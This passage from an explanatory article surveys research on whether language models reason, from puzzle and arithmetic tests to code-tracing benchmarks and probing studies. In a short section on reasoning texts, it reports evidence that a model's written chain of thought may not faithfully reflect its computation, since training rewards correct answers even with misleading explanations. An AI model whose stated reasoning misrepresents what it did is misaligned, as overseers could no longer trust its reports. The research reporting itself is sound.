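Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. In another question, Liam's school supplies total $291, and the irrelevant detail is that prices were 10% lower the year before. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

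Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by treating any mention of a discount as a multiplication. One could reply that nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a pupil who has practised thousands of them might subtract the small kiwis too. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader could be unsure whether to count the donated ones.

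If the models were only following the conventions of school problems, examples that break those conventions should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked questions in the prompt, each with an irrelevant statement that the solution ignored. Llama 3 8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. They also tried giving models eight solved versions of the same question they were about to answer, without the irrelevant statement. This greatly improved some weaker models but did not help the stronger models they tried.

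These are the strongest results in the paper, and the 2026 reanalysis did not cover them. Chance cannot explain drops of 18 to 67 points. But the scores rose quickly from one model to the next, from 54.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 77.4% for o1-preview, so these 2024 results are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that the researchers could make as long as they liked. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

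To move ten disks, you first move the top nine to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the nine on top of it. Moving nine disks works the same way with eight, and so on. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, without changing the rules. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In Checker Jumping, the player swaps a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless the actor's own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle. A program checked every move, and one illegal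 move made the whole answer wrong.

Every model solved almost no puzzles beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and none with nine. Versions of the models without a long chain of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and worse on those of medium difficulty, and they also failed on the hardest. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit.

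The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Models often solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the models failed because the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Critics prefer the explanation that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose, while River Crossing requires a search.

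Shojaee and colleagues gave the models pseudocode for the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to carry it out. Surprisingly, accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping. If the models had failed because they could not find a method, giving them one should have helped, so these results suggest that they had trouble carrying out the steps. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, however, because its pseudocode was a trial-and-error search with backtracking. Following it still means going down many dead ends, which is hard to do accurately in writing.

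### Length limits, impossible puzzles and code

Lawsen (2025) replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models ran out of room. Writing a move takes about ten tokens, so solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the limit of 64,000 allows 12 or 13 disks. The models failed well before that. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues that they stopped early rather than running out of room, and cites outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

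This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but not most of those that Shojaee and colleagues examined. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50 of 255. Saving space could explain why a model stops or summarises, but not why it makes an illegal move. Setting the temperature to zero did not help DeepSeek-R1.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving it. They have since removed those sizes, and point out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

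Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen could not afford enough trials to measure the success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows that software can do it. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks, so a model could recall one. Still, a correct program is a complete statement of the procedure, and in this sense the models had it, but they could not carry it out in text for hundreds of steps.

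*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether models had failed because the answers were too long, the researchers asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule. Asking for a few moves at a time does add a difficulty, because the model has to work out its next moves from the position of the disks.

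The River Crossing results were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved some with 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So one of the 2025 failures came largely from faulty puzzles, while another persisted after researchers removed the suspected cause.

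### Small errors over many steps

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure that persisted. In tasks like addition or the Tower of Hanoi, each step depends on only a few tokens, and the attention mechanism has to ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it does this imperfectly, so each irrelevant token adds a small error. Because the tokens resemble each other, the errors tend to push in the same direction, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold.

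Their formula gives the chance that a model completes a task of length c without a mistake. It has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the noise can lead to a wrong token. When q is 2 the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A model that made independent errors at a fixed rate and had the same accuracy at 100 steps would score 80% at 50 steps and 40% at 200. Noise that builds up therefore produces a flat stretch followed by a steep fall. A sudden fall doesn't prove that a model is using shortcuts, because on Raju and Netrapalli's account it can use the same method throughout and still fail suddenly.

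They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten disks and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt included a simple rule for finding the disk to move at step n, which is to write n in binary and count from the right to the last 1. Step 4 is 100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third disk moves. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study, and the formula fitted the curve.

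A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves of this shape, so the fit is better evidence about the shape than about the attention mechanism. But two other results support this account of the mechanism. On ordinary addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths, and when the prompt forced it to follow one method, the formula worked. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers with a label on each digit marking its place. The labels should help if the model was losing track of which digits to read, and with them Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

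They conclude that these failures are not a "collapse of reasoning", but that depends on what counts as reasoning. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. By that standard the models of 2025 failed, whatever caused the errors. The cause does matter for predicting what better training can fix. Noise can shrink from one model to the next, and as it does, models should be able to handle longer problems.

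Bubeck blames the Apple results on a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. He did not describe the quirk to Quanta or cite a new test of the puzzles, and said that it "would be interesting to revisit those results". GPT-6.1 Sol got nearly all of Mohsenvand's 1,000-digit sums right, and such a sum has about as many columns as the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi has moves. This makes Bubeck's claim more plausible but does not prove it, because a person adding two numbers has to remember only a carry from one column to the next, while the Tower of Hanoi requires keeping track of every disk.

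### Does the written reasoning mean anything?

Kambhampati draws a broader conclusion from such failures. Under his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, the chain of thought works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words need not describe any reasoning, and may not even need to make sense. Once in the input, they make the model more likely to produce a plausible solution resembling those in its training data. He thinks the Apple study exposed the limit of the reasoning covered in training.

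*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) describes an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 found a working plan for 35.6% of Blocks World problems, compared with 78% for ordinary people. The researchers then replaced phrases such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes, without changing the structure of the puzzle. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 0% without a worked example and 2% with one. A model that had learned to plan would have found the renamed puzzle harder to read, but not impossible to solve. However, Shojaee and colleagues note that o1 did much better on such puzzles than earlier models.

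Other evidence concerns the text that models write while they reason, and Quanta Magazine summarises several studies of it:

- In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model that they trained only on correct texts still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.
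- In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
- In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for benchmark mathematics questions had very little effect on the answer. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

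These studies are good evidence against treating a chain of thought as a faithful record of the model's reasoning. William Merrill, who worked on the dots study, says that nothing guarantees that the text means anything. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their reasoning accurately. Training rewards a correct final answer even if the explanation is misleading.

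Dots are weaker evidence for retrieval because they contain nothing that could prompt recall. If they help, the most likely reason is that each extra token gives the network another round of internal calculation, which is less important under the retrieval hypothesis. The model may then be reasoning in a way that its text does not show.

The 30% to 60% figure also means that 40% to 70% of the steps did affect the answer. Even the unnecessary steps may have meaning. Shojaee and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right solution early and then tried wrong ones. Deleting the later attempts would not change the answer, just as crossing out a pupil's needless checks would not. Dalton's tests on long addition also showed that the written steps matter at least sometimes.

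Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) traced models' answers to reasoning questions back to the training documents that had influenced them most. These documents tended to show a method for that kind of problem rather than the answer, which counts against the idea that models simply look up answers they have seen. The finding is less of a problem for Kambhampati, who says that a model assembles its solution from examples of what correct steps look like. Documents that show a method would contain such examples. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model that draws on many worked examples has learned the rule behind them or only how such solutions usually look.

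Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They argue that models extrapolate from their training data, and that the prompt selects what they extrapolate from. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, because the examples add 1 to every sum. Copying the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" would give 11. They infer that models do more than repeat common text. This argument needs some care, because 12 is also the most probable next token given the examples.

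They also cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which models did better than chance at arithmetic in base nine, but much worse than in base ten. This is close to Mitchell's test of adding in other bases, and the models passed it only in part. But "extrapolation" is a loose term. A model that extrapolated correctly to sums of any length in any base would behave exactly like one that had learned to add, so the extrapolation account explains past failures better than it predicts new ones.

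### Any computation, with the right prompt

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, January 2026) proves that a chain of a language model's outputs can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. This rules out one version of some sceptics' claim that language models are incapable of exact reasoning however they are trained.

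The proof uses a Lag system, a very simple machine that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Mathematicians showed long ago that such a system can imitate any computer program. Lewandowski and colleagues built one that does this with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. A language model that gets all 1,857 rules right can therefore run any program, as long as other software stores the string and shows the model the next two symbols at each step.

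This reduced a question about every possible computation to a list they could check. They used an automated search to find a prompt for Llama 4, an open model from Meta, and adjusted it whenever the model got a rule wrong. With the final prompt, the model applied all 1,857 rules correctly at a temperature of zero. Mohsenvand's column-by-column adding system uses the same idea.

Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks. Instead of writing a prompt, they trained a small translator that turned the machine's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols, while the network's random weights stayed fixed. Every design they tried succeeded above a certain size. They conclude that models can compute before training, and that training makes this ability easier to use through ordinary language. They attribute the failures in tests like Apple's to prompts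 that did not bring out the right computation.

The proof is little help in judging whether a model has learned to reason, because it also holds for an untrained network, which cannot solve the phone question or count Oliver's kiwis. The proof also doesn't show how to find a suitable prompt for a given problem. Finding the one for Llama 4 took a search guided by the model's mistakes. When Shojaee and colleagues put the right algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed.

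This may be because a model in the Apple study had to carry out hundreds of steps in one long text that it wrote itself, while Llama 4 received only the fixed prompt and two symbols at each step. If Raju and Netrapalli are right that errors build up with the length of the text, the short input prevents that buildup. The drawback is that ordinary software has to store everything that happened before.

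## Predicting what a program will output

Computer code makes it easy to separate wording from meaning. Renaming a variable everywhere it occurs changes the text of a program but not what the program does. Changing one letter of the input barely alters the text, but the output may be quite different. A model that can work through a program should handle both changes, while one that relies only on what programs usually look like should have trouble with them.

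Here is a short function in Python. What does it return for the word "banana"?

```
def f(text):
    kept = ""
    for letter in text:
        if letter in kept:
            kept = kept.replace(letter, "")
        else:
            kept = kept + letter
    return kept
```

The function reads the word one letter at a time. It adds a letter to `kept` if the letter is not there, and otherwise removes it. After three letters, `kept` is "ban". The second a turns it into "bn", the second n into "b", and the third a into "ba", which is the answer. For "bandana" the answer is "bda".

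*CRUXEval* (2024) tests models on 800 short Python functions. In its output prediction task, a model reads a function and an input and has to give the exact output without running the code. The functions were chosen from 102,000 candidates, each using something from Python's standard library. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the candidates and their sample inputs. By 2026 the best models answered more than 99% of the output prediction questions correctly, but the questions had been public for two years, and each function came with only one input.

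### New inputs and new names

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave each function ten more inputs. A program changed the original input but kept its type, replacing a word with another word or a list with another list, and then ran the function to get the correct output. This worked for 684 of the functions. They tested 14 models, 11 of them open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

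They also changed the functions and kept the original inputs. In one version they replaced every name with a randomly chosen common name from real Python projects. In another they rewrote the code without affecting its result, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or inserting lines that never run. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five models. The "every input" column gives the share of functions for which the model was right on every input.

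| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Every input | New names | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4 | 33.8 | 11.8 | 34.6 | 34.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed on the new inputs, and it cannot have memorised the answers because a program had just generated the questions. GPT-5.2 matched Gemini's score on the original questions but scored about 20 points lower on the new ones. The open models were much less accurate, but their scores fell by only one or two points on average.

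Spiess and colleagues take GPT-5.2's 56% as a sign that it understands programs less reliably than its headline score suggests. That is fair, but the figure is also encouraging. The model got 81% of all its answers right, and if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got every input right for only about one function in ten. It did so for more than half, because its mistakes were concentrated in certain functions.

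Some inputs make a function crash. Given the number 7, the function above raises a `TypeError` because Python cannot loop over a number. On inputs like this, GPT-5 Nano named the right error in 72% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 15%. These scores are from the standard prompt, which asks for a value and doesn't mention errors. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to name the error if the code fails, with one example, the scores rose to 88%, 98% and 81%. Most of the failures therefore came from how the question was asked, although a person who noticed the crash would probably mention it without being told to.

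### Did GPT-5.2 remember the answers?

The best evidence that familiarity raised GPT-5.2's score on the original questions comes from a side experiment. Spiess and colleagues tested the model again with a longer prompt that told it to keep track of types and watch for errors. Its score on the original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, while its score on the new inputs fell only from 79.6% to 76.0%. The longer prompt removed almost all of the model's advantage on the familiar questions.

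GPT-5.2 scored about 99% when the function, the input and the prompt all had their published wording, and 76 to 80% when any of them changed. A model that could solve a bit more than three quarters of the questions and had memorized the answers to the rest would be expected to score this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page for developers gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, and CRUXEval came out in January 2024, so the questions could have been in the training data. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody outside OpenAI can search the training text, and part of the drop with the longer prompt came from the model predicting errors that did not happen.

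A likely reason GPT-5.2 was so much weaker than Gemini on the new inputs is that it did not reason before answering. Memory does not explain the gap. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, and GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*. They also instructed the model to output only the answer, so it had to trace each function without writing down any intermediate values. If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano reasoned first, as reasoning models normally do, the comparison is partly between models that could write out intermediate steps and one that could not. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed copy of a larger model and that compression made it steadier, but they did not test this.

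Gemini 3 Pro kept its score when the inputs and the names changed, so pretraining, which all these models share, does not by itself limit a model to matching surface patterns. GPT-5.2 was brittle in this test because of something the models did not share, such as their settings, their post-training or how much of the benchmark they had seen.

### Longer runs

CRUXEval's functions are 3 to 13 lines long, so near-perfect scores on them say little about longer programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave each one an input that makes it run for a short time and another that makes it run longer. One of the programs reads a string of zeros and ones. Shortened and with its variables renamed, it does this:

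```
zeros = ones = total = 0
for digit in text:
    if digit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total = total + ones
print(total)
```

For the short input, 00110, the program prints 9. For the long input, 01 repeated 501 times, it prints 251,502. A model can get this number by working through all 1,002 digits or by using the pattern in the totals after each repetition, which are 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on. The total after k repetitions is k × (k + 1), so the answer is 501 × 502. The benchmark also includes questions about the values of the variables partway through the run, such as just before the 502nd digit, and when the loop ends.

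The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models, each tested at high reasoning effort and with reasoning off or at its minimum.

| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
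| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The models did much better with reasoning, which supports the explanation of GPT-5.2's scores, but they still did worse on longer runs. Among the four models that reasoned, switching a Python program from its short input to its long one turned 339 right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right. The longer inputs also led to larger numbers and different paths through the code, so length may not be the only cause.

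A further analysis compared different programs within each type of question. Models had about 5% higher odds of a mistake on runs with twice as many steps, a difference small enough to be chance. If a model worked through every step with the same small risk of a slip, doubling the steps would at least double the odds of a mistake. Other differences between the programs could hide part of the effect, but the result suggests that models often skip steps, as a person would after spotting the k × (k + 1) pattern. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model skipped steps, so finding out requires probes of its internal activity.

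The hardest questions came from a single routine in NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. The researchers ran it on 30 inputs and asked four questions about each. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of the 120 right, and every other model and setting got none. Results from one routine don't show how models do on library code in general, but on questions this hard, no model was close to being a reliable substitute for running the code.

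Training can improve this skill directly. The same paper describes Code World Model, which Meta trained on step-by-step records of Python programs running. Adding these records to the training of a version with 8 billion parameters raised its score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model was still only fitting text, but this text recorded what the programs did, so learning to predict it should teach a procedure. The same version did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software (18.6% before and 18.4% after). Tracing a program and repairing one seem to be largely separate skills, at least in a model of that size.

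### Names that point the wrong way

Spiess and colleagues picked their new names at random. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of misleading names. Their method, Face/Off, produces several versions of a piece of code that behave identically. In the anonymous version, the names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`. In the confusing version, they come from an unrelated piece of code, so a function that sorts a list might be called `send_email`.

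In one test, the model saw a piece of code and had to choose between two descriptions, one of that code and one of the code that had supplied its confusing names. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers did not ask models to predict outputs.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
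| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |

Three of the four models did just as well without meaningful names, so they could work out what the code did without them. With confusing names they were wrong about a quarter of the time, because they followed the names instead of the code. GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than guessing.

Anonymous names reduced accuracy more when the model had to judge whether a single description matched the code. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.7% with anonymous names and to 67.9% with confusing ones. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, even though the function's first line already calculated an average.

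These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without a long chain of thought, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to current models, but the cause is more lasting. In ordinary code, names nearly always match what the code does, so a model that lowers its prediction loss will learn to rely on them. This leads to mistakes when the names are wrong, even though the code alone determines the answer. But when Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable that the surrounding lines already determined, changing its name made little difference, between 3 points down and 2 points up. In the other tests, warning the models that names might be unreliable and telling them to replace the names before answering closed part of the gap but never all of it.

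People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression of what a program does. Relying on names therefore does not show that a reader cannot follow code. The important difference is whether the reader notices that the names conflict with the code and goes back to check it, which the models in this study often failed to do.

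### Following rules from the prompt

A hard test of whether a model follows rules is to give it new ones. In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that language models of the time wrote incorrect code when an earlier line had swapped the names of two built-in Python functions. Newer tests put an entire set of rules in the prompt.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, wrote a formal rule for each kind of step in a small language resembling C. Under one rule, for example, a plus sign between two numbers gives their sum. They then changed the rules so that the plus sign meant subtraction, making 2 + 2 equal 0. Eleven leading models predicted the final values of variables with up to 90% accuracy under the normal rules. Under altered rules or with more complicated programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points. When models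 had to list every step and the rule it used, the best got 35% right.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, later set models an easier task than listing every step. The models had to predict only whether a program runs or fails and, if it fails, which rule it breaks. The researchers took 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each, with one fault per copy, such as a division by zero or an undeclared variable. They used the normal symbols, a swapped version in which plus and minus trade meanings, as do × and ÷, and a version with unfamiliar symbols such as ★ for plus. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the three strongest, on short programs written by people (typically 19 lines) and on long, randomly generated ones (typically 786 lines).

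| Model | Short, normal | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Long, normal | Long, swapped | Long, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on habits from training instead of applying the rules. The results on long programs and from weaker models support this. But DeepSeek-Qwen got 98% on short programs whose symbols it had to look up in the prompt, so it was applying the supplied rules almost perfectly there. It did worse when familiar symbols were given different meanings.

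On short programs with swapped symbols, most of the models' errors may come from division by zero. In the swapped version × means division, so `3045 * 0` is a division by zero that looks like an ordinary multiplication. Division by zero accounts for one question in six. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 83%, slightly above what the three models scored. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell when they swapped the symbols. People make the same kind of mistake when a familiar sign changes its meaning, but a person checking carefully against a written list of rules should catch it.

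The marking was also strict. DeepSeek-Qwen correctly explained that one five-line program takes a remainder after dividing by zero, but the researchers marked its answer wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. None of the three models is close to the best commercial systems of 2026, which this study did not include.

### Languages with hardly any training text

Writing programs in an obscure language tests something similar, because the model has seen few examples and has to work from the language's rules. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five languages that their inventors had made deliberately awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or write a character, and repeat a stretch of code until a cell reaches zero. To calculate 3 × 2, a programmer can write

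```
+++[>++<-]
```

This program sets the first cell to 3, then repeatedly adds 2 to the next cell and subtracts 1 from the first until the first reaches 0. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra found about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 125 as Whitespace.

One study tested models on writing programs in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages, with each language's documentation in the prompt. It used 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, and every problem solved in those languages was in the easiest group. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the score by 0.8 points on average. In the rarest languages, most programs broke the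 language's basic rules and would not run. In Brainfuck, many programs ran but gave the wrong output, often because the model had lost track of which memory cell it was on.

Later tests with coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, weakened what had looked like strong evidence that the models' skill depends on familiar text. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents the same problems in four of the languages. GPT-5.4, one of the five models in the first test, solved 99.7% of the problems with these tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Weaker agents did much worse, and Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

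The strongest agents usually avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, ran the result, and corrected the Python. In one case, Claude wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Claude's Brainfuck score fell from 64 out of 80 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29.

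These agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and the computer did the checking. But writing a Brainfuck generator still requires working out how to print a decimal number using only steps of one, and training text contains little help with that. The ban on generators also made hardly any difference in Whitespace. GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first test, even with five rounds of error messages, but it solved all 80 when it could run its programs without limit and keep its files from one problem to the next. This comes close to Mitchell's test of learning to add in a new base, except that her learner would not need an interpreter to point out the mistakes.

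Sharma and colleagues wrote down Claude Opus's strategy and gave it to weaker agents, which barely improved. When they supplied a small library of Python code for building generators, with no solved problems in it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not improve with either the strategy or the library.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports a similar advantage in Cangjie, a real but little-used language. An agent that could explore the documentation and test its code did much better than models that were trained on Cangjie or given extracts from the documentation. Its success depended on clear documentation and informative error messages. The researchers kept the problems simple to separate learning the language from difficult reasoning.

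## Looking for symbols inside the network

To tell whether a model follows each variable through a program or skips steps, researchers have to examine its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. If a probe can read a variable's current value from this activity on new examples, the information is present in the network. The network may not use it, though, so researchers also need interventions.

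### A robot on a grid

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid. The programs had no loops or conditions and used only five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`.

Suppose the robot starts facing up and runs `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. It moves up one square, turns to face right, and moves one square to the right. The training text left out the states between the first and the last. Each of the 500,000 examples gave five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program, which had six to ten instructions. The network was trained only to predict the next token of this text. To test it, Jin and Rinard gave it new pairs of grids and let it write the program.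 By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the correct final grids.

For the first half of training, the network mostly wrote repetitive programs, and at one point it responded to every request with nine `pickMarker` instructions in a row. Over the next quarter its programs became as varied as real ones, but only about 25% were correct by the end of that quarter. In the last quarter the variety stayed the same and accuracy rose above 90%. The network had learned what programs look like well before it learned what they do. Its programs also became shorter, on average, than the ones it had trained on, even as more of them were correct. This is partly because the researchers always took the most probable token, but one would not expect it from a network that only copied the look of its training text.

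Jin and Rinard then looked for the robot's intermediate states inside the network. Just before the network wrote each instruction, they averaged its activity over all layers. They trained probes on these averages to predict three facts about the robot after that instruction: its position relative to the starting square, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the averaged activity, scored 63.2% on average over the three facts. Probes with one and two extra layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs.

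The network's activity also contained some information about instructions it had not yet written. The largest probe predicted the robot's state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy. Perfect knowledge of the current state, combined with the assumption that it would not change, would give 75.6%. The probe beat this baseline despite being far from perfect on the current state, so the network had probably determined part of the program in advance.

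### Changing what the instructions mean

These scores have another possible explanation. The network's activity might contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned from its many training examples to run the program itself. The probe's success would then be no evidence about the network.

Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings and running the same programs again. They then trained new probes to predict the new states from the network's original activity. If the activity records only the instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. If it contains the robot's real state, the new probe has to translate that state into a different one and should do worse.

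In one version, they swapped left and right, so `move`, `turnRight`, `move` takes the robot one square up and one to the left. In a more drastic version, `move` turns the robot left and `turnRight` moves it forward, so the same program takes the robot one square to the left and leaves it facing down. The table gives the probes' scores in per cent.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
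|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One extra layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two extra layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

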